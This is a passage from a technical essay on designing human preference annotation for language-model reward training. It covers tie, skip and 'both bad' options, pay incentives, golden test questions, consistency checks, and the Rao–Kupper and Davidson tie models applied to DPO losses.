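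An exception is *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025). Annotators could choose among three strengths of preference in each direction (slightly better, better, much better), or answer "Neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. The researchers left out a tie to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look more closely at small differences, and they cite Meta's Llama 2 as one precedent for forcing a choice. Annotators could also skip tasks they were unable to rate.

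There is some evidence that the format brought out small differences. The same annotators also rated each response separately from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and in 45.5% of the pairs they rated equally, they still preferred one response overall. This shows an advantage over separate ratings, but not over comparisons with a tie button, which the study didn't offer.

Although annotators had to choose a side, combining their answers still produced ties. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar answers and rounded to the nearest whole number. Two votes of "Response 1 is slightly better" and one of "Response 2 is slightly better" average to a third of a point, which rounds to zero. The researchers dropped the 22% of samples that ended at zero as unreliable, along with the 10% of tasks where even the most similar answers were far apart. None of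 these forced choices were used to train the reward model. The individual answers are still useful for analysis, but a developer who intends to discard averages near zero should consider the cost of collecting the judgements that produce them.

Strength is worth recording only if training uses it. Let $m$ be 1, 2 or 3 for the three strengths, and let $\Delta$ be the reward gap in favour of the preferred response. Wang and colleagues compared the plain loss with two others:

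$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \ell_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin loss, which comes from Llama 2, requires a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the annotator reported a stronger preference. The scaled loss instead gives a "much better" three times the weight of a "slightly better", without changing the target gap. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the plain and margin losses both reached 91.5% and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. When training started from a model already fitted to the helpfulness ratings, the plain, margin and scaled losses reached 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%. The scaled loss's gain of about one point over the plain loss is small, but it required no extra annotation, because annotators had already reported how strong their preferences were. The scaled loss also fits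 what the dots suggest about guesses, because a hesitant choice still changes the scores, but by less.

Annotators for Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Meta merged the top two for training and discarded the rest. Liu, Pan and colleagues consider this a waste of labels and propose giving each possible answer a number between 0 and 1 to use as the target probability in the cross-entropy loss. A tie becomes 0.5. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response.

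Defining the word is a good idea, since one annotator's "slightly" may be another's "clearly". But with this definition, annotators would report what they think others prefer instead of their own preference. In the earlier example, where 60 people always choose A and 40 always choose B, a well-informed supporter of B who followed the instructions would have to choose A, so the data would no longer show the persistent disagreement.

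The theory also assumes that the average label equals the share of the population that prefers a given answer, whatever scale annotators use. Suppose that 80% of people prefer A and the scale has only "better", "same" and "worse", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.8 if 60% of annotators answer "better" and 40% answer "same". But if every annotator correctly estimates the share at 80% and picks the nearest value, they all answer "better" and the average is 1. Liu, Pan and colleagues regard this assumption as no stricter than the usual one for two-way labels, but it would fail if real annotators rounded in the same direction.

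Their experiments don't test this assumption, because a large reward model generated the labels in a way that satisfies it. Under those favourable conditions, finer scales improved accuracy on unfamiliar data but barely changed it on data like the training set. On RewardBench, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 76.7% with two-way labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored 82.4%, 85.8% and 85.8%. Most of the benefit came from adding the middle answer, so a long scale may not be worth the extra thought annotators must give it.

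Chatbot Arena lets users declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a median tie rate of 11.4%, with one pair in ten above 22.9%. Ties are informative in an evaluation because a customer choosing between two models wants to know how often the choice makes no difference.

The "both bad" option lets annotators distinguish two bad answers from two excellent ones. If they call both pairs ties, a reward model fitted to the comparisons can't learn that distinction, because it learns only the differences in reward between answers. Developers can also count the "both bad" labels to find prompts that need better candidate answers before anyone compares more of them. If the policy will sometimes write bad answers to a prompt, it is still useful for annotators who choose "both bad" to judge which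 answer does less harm.

Each answer should also have only one meaning. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) used A, B, "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge" for a blind check of model responses against reference answers. The instructions are otherwise clear. Annotators put correctness first, consider length and fluency only when the responses are otherwise level, and may declare a tie when the responses are equivalent. But "Both bad / cannot judge" combines a judgement that both responses are wrong with a request to pass the pair to someone else because the annotator can't judge it.

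### How pay changes the use of a skip button

Suppose an annotator earns 30 cents per pair, and a careful comparison takes two minutes while clicking any button takes ten seconds. Careful work earns her $9 an hour. If the developer pays only for labels, random clicking earns $108 an hour and skipping earns nothing, so even an honest annotator loses money by skipping a pair she can't judge. If the developer pays the same for a skip, skipping everything also earns $108 an hour. Hourly pay removes the incentive to do either, but a quota of labels per hour restores the incentive to click randomly.

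Paying for correct answers gives finer control. Let a correct answer earn $c$, a wrong one nothing and a skip $s$. An annotator who thinks she is right with probability $p$ expects to earn more by answering if $pc > s$, so she should skip when $p < s/c$. With 10 cents for a correct answer and 6 for a skip, the threshold is 60%. A fine of $w$ for wrong answers raises the threshold to $(s+w)/(c+w)$. If a correct answer still earns 10 cents, a 10-cent fine and 2 cents for a skip also give a threshold of 60%. If skips earn nothing and wrong answers carry no fine, she should always guess.

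The choice of threshold depends on how useful guesses are. If an annotator's guesses were right 65% of the time, as the dots suggest, and she knew it, she would answer at a threshold of 60% and skip at 70%. But people don't know their own accuracy that well. The calculation also leaves out the effort of reading, and an annotator who is paid 6 cents for skipping may decide to skip before reading anything.

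A more basic difficulty with preference data is that annotators legitimately differ, so there is no correct label to check their answers against (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025). Checking them against other annotators' answers instead can suppress minority preferences. If the population is again split 60–40 in favor of A, and annotators earn 10 cents for matching another annotator and 5 cents for skipping, someone who prefers B earns 4 cents on average by answering honestly, 5 by skipping and 6 by choosing A. She then has an incentive to misreport her preference once she notices that most annotators prefer A.

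Hidden test questions avoid this by basing bonuses only on pairs with a clear answer. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose paying annotators a base salary, plus a bonus if they do well enough on test questions mixed in with the ordinary ones. The test questions need answers that are close to certain, or a thoughtful annotator could fail them. They also need to resemble the ordinary pairs, or annotators could concentrate only on the tests. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred test questions.

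Researchers tried two kinds of test on 90 people from the recruitment site Prolific. Some tests were real pairs on which a reward model had been very confident, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each kind, the researchers compared accuracy on the ordinary pairs between annotators who answered every test correctly and those who missed at least one. The difference was larger when the tests were real pairs. An instruction is easy to spot, so it mainly catches people who aren't reading at all.

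A reward model can find the test questions with little effort, but annotators then earn their bonus partly by agreeing with an earlier model. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts filter the model's suggestions. They also prove that extra questions help less when annotators respond to the incentive. A longer test makes a pass more predictable, so annotators can reduce their effort until they are just above the pass mark. The variance of the test result therefore shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ for $n$ questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4, whereas it would fall exponentially if the annotator's effort stayed fixed.

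If skipping a test question counts as a failure, annotators will soon avoid skipping anywhere, because they can't tell which pairs are tests. If skips don't count at all, someone can skip every pair and never fail a test. A sensible compromise is to count skips on very easy tests against the annotator, and to add tests where the correct answer is a tie, such as two identical responses, or a skip, such as a response that failed to load.

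Even then, the developer learns little from the tests about the hard pairs, which matter most here. Someone clicking A or B at random had about one chance in 5,000 of passing the 20 traps in the dot experiment, but an annotator who looks carefully at easy pairs and guesses on the hard ones passes every time. For the hard pairs, the developer has to rely on the wording of the instructions and on annotators trusting that they won't be penalized for an honest skip.

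### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned annotators of language-model responses to forced choice or a skip option and compared the resulting data. The evidence comes from studies of how people judge dots, photographs and sounds, from opinion polls, and from datasets in which every annotator used the same format. Nobody can yet say from direct evidence how often a forced guess about two chatbot answers agrees with an expert.

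Copying the dot experiment to find out would take a lot of annotators' time. With 9,332 answers per format, that experiment measured the accuracy of guesses only to within 13 points. Getting to within 5 points the same way would take about 66,000 answers per format if annotators were unsure as often as the dot participants, and each answer would take minutes instead of seconds.

A far more efficient method would be to ask annotators who press "not sure" which response they would pick if they had to. With 931 such guesses and an expert answer for each pair, the developer could estimate how often the guesses match the expert answers, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The follow-up question is also useful outside experiments, because it records the annotator's preference and marks it as a guess, so the developer can decide later whether to train on it. Learning whether the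 "not sure" button makes people less careful on the other pairs would still require random assignment.

### A choice of format, and wording for the instructions

These recommendations follow from evidence about other tasks and from the incentives above, so a developer should try them on a small batch first.

| Situation | Answers to offer | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests that most annotators can judge | A or B, each "slightly" or "clearly" better | Training that ignores strength treats guesses as firm preferences |
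| Many pairs with nearly equivalent responses | The same, plus a tie | Some annotators declare ties far more readily than others |
| Specialist subjects | The same, plus "can't judge" with a reason, and a route to a specialist | Skips can remove whole topics from the data |
| Prompts on which both responses often fail | The same, plus "both bad", then a question about which is less bad | Annotators may use "both bad" to avoid reading closely |
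| Ranking finished models | A, B, tie and "both bad" | Leaving ties out hides how often the models are equally good |
| Pay per label with no test questions | Fix the pay and add tests before adding a skip | Unpaid skips lead to guessing, and paid skips lead to skipping |

The wording below suits a project that mixes everyday and specialist prompts. Annotators give their own preference, and any predictions about other people go in a separate question. They can also choose between saying that the two responses are equally good and saying that they don't know enough to judge.

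> Read the prompt and both responses in full. First check whether each response is correct. If both are, choose the one you would rather have received if you had written the prompt. Choose "clearly better" if you would expect to make the same choice tomorrow, or "slightly better" if you lean towards one response but could imagine changing your mind. Choose "about equally good" if you understood both responses and wouldn't mind which one you received. Please don't use this answer because the subject is unfamiliar. Choose "both bad" if you understood both responses and neither should go to a user. We will then ask which one is less bad. Choose "can't judge" if you don't know enough about the subject, if part of a response is missing, or if these instructions don't cover the case, and tell us which reason applies. If the subject is the problem, we will ask which response you would pick if you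 had to, and record your answer as a guess. You are paid for your time, whichever answer you choose. Some pairs have a known answer, which is sometimes "about equally good" or "can't judge".

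## Measuring how consistent annotators are

The sample instructions ask annotators to choose "clearly better" only if they expect to make the same choice tomorrow. A developer can check whether they do by asking them to judge the same pairs again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. Choices of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

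### Checks to build into a batch

The simplest check is to show an annotator the same pair twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, ideally in another session and with at least 20 other items in between, so that annotators are less likely to remember their answers. If five annotators each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents per item, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

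They also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to find people who click at random but not to rank everyone else. If the developer uses 20 repeats and requires at least 15 matching answers, a random clicker fails 98% of the time, but someone who repeats 80% of her answers in the long run still fails one time in five.

The repeat should show the two responses in the opposite order. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response will then contradict herself every time, whereas in the original order she would look consistent. If she contradicts herself only occasionally, the developer can check which side she clicked on those pairs. Random slips should put both clicks on the left about as often as both on the right, so a strong imbalance suggests a habit. Such habits may depend on the layout. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found none when the responses were side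 by side. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), however, 94 people rated responses one after the other, as text or as speech, and the second response scored about 2.6 points higher out of 100.

Rewording the question tests whether an annotator reacts to the content or to particular words. The same person can see both versions on different days, or different people can see different versions. The second design needs no extra labels, but it makes it harder to tell a wording effect from a difference between people. The two versions must ask for the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but not "accurate" and "accurate and complete", because "complete" adds a criterion.

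Giving some pairs to several annotators shows where they disagree. If a prompt has three or more responses, the developer can also look for circles, where an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone who clicks at random produces a circle in a quarter of all triples. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that even qualified evaluators often contradicted themselves or produced circles when the responses were complex and high-quality. The researchers estimate that a full set of such checks would require 19,500 expert judgements, cost about $82,000 and take 100 days, so most developers can check only a sample.

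| Check | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair, same order | Random clicks, slips, wavering | Side habits, remembered answers |
| Same pair, swapped order | The same, plus side habits | Fixed rules of thumb, such as picking the longer response |
| Reworded prompt | Reactions to surface wording | Biases that both wordings trigger |
| Same pair, several people | Pairs on which people differ | Mistakes that everyone makes |
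| Circles among three responses | Contradictions without an exact repeat | Fixed rules of thumb |
| Two identical responses | Inattention | Trouble with hard pairs |

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combines several of these checks in a study where annotators rated how similar two responses were. Annotators saw some pairs again in reversed order after a long delay, and they gave identical responses the top similarity score in 31 of 32 cases. Although they were paying attention, they agreed with one another much less about similarity of meaning, the harder judgement, than about similarity of form.

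None of these checks can identify an annotator who consistently interprets "helpful" in her own way. To find such annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria.

### From an agreement rate to an error rate

Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each label is wrong independently with probability $e$. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

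$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

An agreement rate of 73% then implies that $e$ is about 16%. But the same rate would arise without any errors if every pair had a reward gap of about 1.65. Annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model would then choose the higher-scoring response 84% of the time, and the other 16% of choices would be legitimate minority preferences. We can't tell from forced choices alone which explanation is correct.

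The true error rate could also be higher than 16%, because annotators may make the same mistake. Suppose a tenth of the pairs contain a confident falsehood that fools everybody, and each label on the remaining pairs is independently wrong 5% of the time. Annotators then agree 91% of the time, which the formula converts to an error rate of 4.5%, but the true rate is 14.5%. The formula also assumes that annotators are equally accurate, yet a flawless annotator paired with one who errs 27% of the time would also give 73% agreement.

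Comparing agreement between annotators with each annotator's agreement with herself when she labels the same pair twice shows how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. If two annotators disagree on 27% of pairs and a typical annotator contradicts herself on 10%, then 17 of the 27 percentage points come from such differences, provided she doesn't remember her first answers.

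Early papers on language models mostly reported only the first of these two rates. Broukhim and colleagues cite 73–77% for the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and 63% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. InstructGPT's annotators were at the low end of the summarization range. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, paid annotators rejudged a sample of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and matched the original labels 59% of the time.

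| Study | Agreement | Error rate if all disagreement is error | Reward gap if none is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, 2020 | 73–77% | 13–16% | 1.65–1.88 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 72.6% | 16% | 1.63 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 63% | 25% | 1.13 |
| *Tracing How Annotators Think* | 59% | 29% | 0.91 |

Broukhim and colleagues warn against comparing such percentages directly. They prefer the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses and not from the raters or from chance. For one person rating text it was only 0.24. If $\rho$ is the value for one rater, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

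$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

which gives 0.56 for four raters and 0.74 for nine. A reliable average means that another nine people from the same population would give a similar average. The nine may still disagree strongly with one another.

### Similar items, different scores

The most detailed evidence on inconsistency comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who studied two existing datasets. In PRISM, about 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and scored the models' responses from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. By this criterion, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of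 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

The 19.9% depends heavily on which pairs one counts. In a robustness check that applied the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent. The responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the other 71, the annotator may have had a reason to score the two responses differently.

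The PluriHarms figure probably overstates inconsistency. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these pairs the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. By the counts in their appendix, annotators agreed in 106 cases, rating that prompt more harmful by over 15 points. So 44% of the 240 inconsistencies are reasonable distinctions.

The three pairs they judged equivalent give a cleaner test. In these pairs, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. Scores differed by more than 30 points 5% of the time for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and 24% of the time for two requests about defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator gave the reactor requests 100 and 0. The unfamiliar technical language may have made the wording matter more, though three pairs are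 too few to settle that.

Next, the researchers examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. They sorted the cases by hand:

- They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, meaning that the annotator had no real preference to report. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.
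- Another 14 (32%) were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
- Four (9%) were measurement artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a response that merely repeated the prompt.
- The last (2%) was a genuine but unsettled view about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

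The researchers made this classification by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could about a greeting, which explains why all 18 cases with greetings and similar exchanges ended up as non-attitudes. They also selected only cases with large differences, so the 57% isn't the share of all annotations that lack an underlying preference.

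Annotators can score inconsistently and still choose consistently. If an annotator scores A 80 and B 60 on Monday, then 60 and 40 on Tuesday, both scores fail the 15-point test although she prefers A both times. If she scores them 71 and 70, then 70 and 71, both pass although her preference has reversed. The study therefore doesn't estimate how many pairwise labels would change if annotators repeated the comparisons.

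### Inconsistency and leniency

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' inconsistencies don't cancel out in a large dataset, as random errors might. In PluriHarms, they compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much the ratings varied across random sets of prompts. The half of annotators with less variation within themes rated content 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The correlation between annotators' inconsistency on this measure and their mean harm ratings was −0.65.

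However, the measure uses different prompts, so an annotator who carefully separates mild requests about self-harm from severe ones also counts as inconsistent. The upper limit of the scale could also explain part of the correlation, because an annotator strict enough to rate everything in a harmful theme near 100 has little room to vary within it.

The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, which simulates panels of five, 17 prompts changed verdict when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and another 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. It isn't clear how these counts produce 18.6%. A changed verdict also doesn't show which verdict was right, and on prompts near the dividing line, two panels of five will sometimes differ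 by chance.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency isn't simply due to inattention, because it persists among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently, and because it varies with wording and content. This argument is more persuasive for the reactor requests than for the greeting, where someone may have moved the slider without thinking.

The researchers accept that richer noise models exist, with separate error rates for people and items, but argue that their four categories call for different remedies. A developer should exclude a non-attitude but repair a confusing interface, and an error rate can't be used to tell which is needed. The researchers also argue that ordinary noise models are badly suited to errors that lean towards leniency, although this argument depends on the disputed measure of inconsistency.

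They answer the complaint that repeats cost too much by arguing that a small repeated subset already helps. They also argue that safety training, personalization and evaluation still depend on human feedback, in response to the suggestion that automated rewards will make it less important. They concede that the effect on trained models may be negligible, which is the most practical objection. Their results leave that question open because they didn't train a reward model with and without the inconsistent annotators.

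### Why annotators disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the items, the task and the annotators. A developer would want to know which matters most, because ambiguous prompts, confusing instructions and careless workers need different solutions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes of disagreement in the items being compared. They used MultiPref, in which four people compared each pair, and Nvidia's HelpSteer2, in which annotators rated each response separately. After setting aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences, they found opposing preferences in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting was a factor in 20% and 32% respectively, and ambiguous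 prompts in 20% and 22%. Many pairs had more than one cause. In MultiPref, 20% of the disagreements were about which of two refusals was better.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotator error. That is plausible for length and layout, but their method would have had trouble finding annotator errors, because a slip isn't visible in the responses, while almost any two responses differ in length or format. Their category for errors, which covers 14% and 24% of the disagreements, concerns mistakes in the responses that annotators may have missed or weighed differently. They also didn't ask the annotators for their reasons or show them the pairs again, so they couldn't distinguish a stable preference for short answers from a passing one.

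How annotators read is also related to whether they agree. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, 300 people compared pairs of responses in blurred text that they revealed with the mouse, and three of them judged each of the 1,000 pairs. They reread something in 54% of trials, most often the response they went on to choose. This rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with one another. Those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often, which suggests indecision, and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315.

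These differences are too small to identify a bad label from reading behaviour alone, but a developer could use them to choose which pairs to have labelled again. The recordings also show that people often decided before reaching the end, skipping about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. All three annotators could miss a serious mistake in the last paragraph, and their agreement would make the label look reliable.

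Inconsistent annotators seem hard to screen out in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in their measure of inconsistency. Inconsistency varied more between harm themes than between annotators.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested ratings against comparisons in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They gave 33 graduate students 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset, with two students judging each pair. The students rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same responses side by side, with "none" as a possible answer. The students agreed with each other no more on comparisons (0.43) than on ratings (0.48), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This casts some doubt on the usual reason for collecting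 comparisons, which is that people make them more consistently than they give scores.

Comparisons and ratings also produced different labels. A student's comparison matched her ratings on only 60% of pairs, though most mismatches involved a tie in one format. Students reversed their preference between formats on 12% of pairs, while two students comparing the same pair chose opposite responses on 19%.

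Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in themselves, because the items that caused sharp disagreement in one format overlapped only about 25% with those in the other. But with two labels per item, chance largely determines which items look ambiguous. Suppose a fifth of the items were contentious in both formats, and that two people disagreed sharply 40% of the time on those items and 6% of the time on the rest. About 13% of items would then cause sharp disagreement in each format, but only 27% of the items that did so in one format would also do so in the other. An overlap of 25% is therefore compatible with a stable set of contentious items.

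The students' 12% reversal rate is also hard to interpret. The researchers didn't repeat the comparisons in the same format, so we can't tell how many of the reversals would have appeared even if the task hadn't changed.

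## Training on tied pairs

Ties accounted for most of the mismatches between the students' ratings and their comparisons. A developer who offers a tie button will collect many ties, and the plain Bradley–Terry loss can't use them because it requires a winner and a loser. She can pick a winner at random, drop the pair, keep it with a target of 50/50 (as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017), or switch to a model that gives a tie its own probability.

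Labelling each tied pair by a coin toss has nearly the same effect as training towards 50/50. If $P$ is the predicted chance that A wins, the loss with a coin toss is $-\log P$ half of the time and $-\log(1-P)$ the other half, so its average is exactly the 50/50 loss. With enough data, both methods lead to the same scores, though the coin toss adds noise to training. Dropping ties or modelling them can lead to different scores, and which scores are right depends on why people declare ties.

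### Two models of a tie

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds on two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that statisticians developed to handle ties, one by Rao and Kupper (1967) and one by Davidson (1970).

Rao and Kupper started from perception. A judge senses the gap between two items with some random error, and if the difference she senses is too small, she declares a tie. Write $\Delta$ for the reward gap $r(x,A)-r(x,B)$ and $\theta \ge 1$ for the tie parameter. Then

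$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+\theta}, \qquad P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{\Delta}}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = (\theta^2-1)\,P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ A)$$

The judge's threshold is $\log\theta$, in the same units as the reward. With $\theta = 1$ there are no ties and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry. Two equally good responses tie with probability $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$, which is one-third for $\theta = 2$ and one-half for $\theta = 3$.

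Davidson started from a rule about choice, known as Luce's choice axiom. Under this rule, the odds of A winning against B winning should be $e^{\Delta}$ even when the judge may also declare a tie. Rao and Kupper's model breaks the rule. Davidson kept it, and added the requirement that the chance of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. With a tie parameter $\nu \ge 0$, this gives

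$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+2\nu}$$

Equally good responses now tie with probability $\nu/(1+\nu)$, and $\nu = 0$ gives Bradley–Terry again.

### One pair under each treatment

Suppose A is better than B by a true gap of 1, and annotators follow Rao and Kupper's model with $\theta = 2$. A wins 57.6% of the time, B wins 15.5%, and the other 26.9% of answers are ties. If a developer breaks the ties with a coin, A gets half of them and its share rises to 71.0%. The Bradley–Terry estimate of the gap is then $\log(0.710/0.290)$, or 0.90. If she drops the ties instead, the estimate is $\log(57.6/15.5)$, or 1.31.

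Dropping ties overstates the gap between two responses because the threshold turns a larger share of the weaker response's wins into ties. Without a threshold, A would win 73.1% of the time and B 26.9%. The threshold turns about a fifth of A's wins and more than two-fifths of B's into ties.

Now suppose annotators follow Davidson's model with $\nu = \tfrac12$, so that equally good responses again tie a third of the time. A wins 50.6%, B wins 18.6%, and 30.7% are ties. When the developer drops the ties, the ratio of A's wins to B's is

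$$\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{-\Delta/2}} = e^{\Delta}$$

The shared denominator cancels in the ratio of the two win probabilities, which removes $\nu$. If she drops the ties, she loses some data but the gap stays at exactly 1, whereas breaking them by coin toss now shrinks it to 0.66.

| Treatment of ties | Fitted gap if annotators follow Rao–Kupper | Fitted gap if annotators follow Davidson |
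|---|---|---|
| Coin toss or 50/50 target | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Drop the pair | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Rao–Kupper model, $\theta = 2$ | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Davidson model, $\nu = \tfrac12$ | 1.36 | 1.00 |

Fitting the wrong model of ties can be less accurate than breaking the ties by coin toss. In the Rao–Kupper column, the estimate from Davidson's model is off from the true gap by 0.36, compared with 0.10 for coin tosses.

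Errors of this size can change the policy substantially. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's preference for A over B is about 22 times as strong with a gap of 1.31 as with a gap of 1, and about a third as strong with a gap of 0.90. If every gap in the data grew by the same factor, the developer could correct for this by raising $\beta$ by that factor. Small gaps do change by a roughly constant factor. Under Rao and Kupper's model with $\theta = 2$, dropping ties stretches them by a third and coin tosses shrink them by a ninth. But for large gaps the excess from dropping ties levels off at 0.69 and the shortfall from coin tosses at 0.22, so no single $\beta$ corrects every gap. Under Davidson's model the shortfall from coin tosses keeps growing, and a true gap of 4 becomes 2.5.

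The two models differ most on lopsided pairs. At a gap of 4, annotators with these tie parameters would declare a tie 11.7% of the time under Davidson's model but only 2.6% of the time under Rao and Kupper's. A developer with repeated labels on some pairs could fit both models and check which better predicts the ties on lopsided pairs. One tie parameter may also be too few, since people differ so much in how readily they declare a tie. With enough labels from each annotator, the developer could fit a separate threshold for each.

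For pairs of models in the Chatbot Arena data, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and estimated margin. Both tie models predict that ties become rarer as the margin grows, so the correlation doesn't favour either. Counting ties as half a vote for each side lowered the estimated margins among the closest pairs, so the paper describes its own practice of discarding ties as a best case. This agrees with the table, where settling ties by coin toss always gives a smaller gap than dropping them. Whether discarding ties exaggerates the margin depends on how users decided to call a tie.

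### Are forced labels on ties random?

The 0.90 in the table comes from a general formula. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, also argued for training language models with Rao and Kupper's model. They asked what happens if annotators would like to declare ties but must choose a winner, and the developer fits Bradley–Terry to the result. The fitted gap is

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}$$

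The second term always has the opposite sign to $\Delta$, so forced choice understates the gap. The shortfall is at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.22 for $\theta = 2$ and 0.96 for $\theta = 5$.

The derivation assumes that an annotator who would have declared a tie picks each response with equal probability. This assumption is odd given Rao and Kupper's account of perception, in which a sensed difference below the threshold still favors one response. If a forced annotator follows even her faintest impression, she picks A whenever the sensed difference is positive, which has probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73.1%. The fitted gap is then 1, so forced choice causes no bias. She picks A in 57.7% of the comparisons she would have called ties.

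Guesses in the dot experiment also seem to have beaten chance, so the coin-toss assumption is probably too pessimistic for some tasks. If annotators follow their faint impressions only some of the time, the fitted gap in the example lies between 0.90 and 1, much closer to the true gap than the 1.31 from offering a tie button and then dropping the ties. A developer who must use the plain loss, and whose annotators have a perceptual threshold, would do better to force answers than to offer a tie option and discard the ties.

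### Ties in the DPO loss

The same models carry over to DPO, with the gap between the policy's implicit rewards for A and B, written $\Delta_\pi$, in place of $\Delta$. The formula for the implicit reward comes from the objective with the KL penalty and doesn't depend on Bradley–Terry. Chen and colleagues could therefore put $\Delta_\pi$ into either tie model and take the negative logarithm. Rao and Kupper's chance of a win for A is $\sigma(\Delta - \log\theta)$, which gives

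$$\ell_{\text{win}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_\pi - \log\theta)$$

$$\ell_{\text{tie}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_\pi - \log\theta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta_\pi - \log\theta) - \log(\theta^2-1)$$

The loss for a win is the ordinary DPO loss with a fixed margin of $\log\theta$. The loss for a tie is the loss for a win by A plus the loss for a win by B, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. For Davidson's model the two losses are

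$$\ell_{\text{win}} = \log\!\big(1+e^{-\Delta_\pi}+2\nu e^{-\Delta_\pi/2}\big), \qquad \ell_{\text{tie}} = \ell_{\text{win}} + \frac{\Delta_\pi}{2} - \log 2\nu$$

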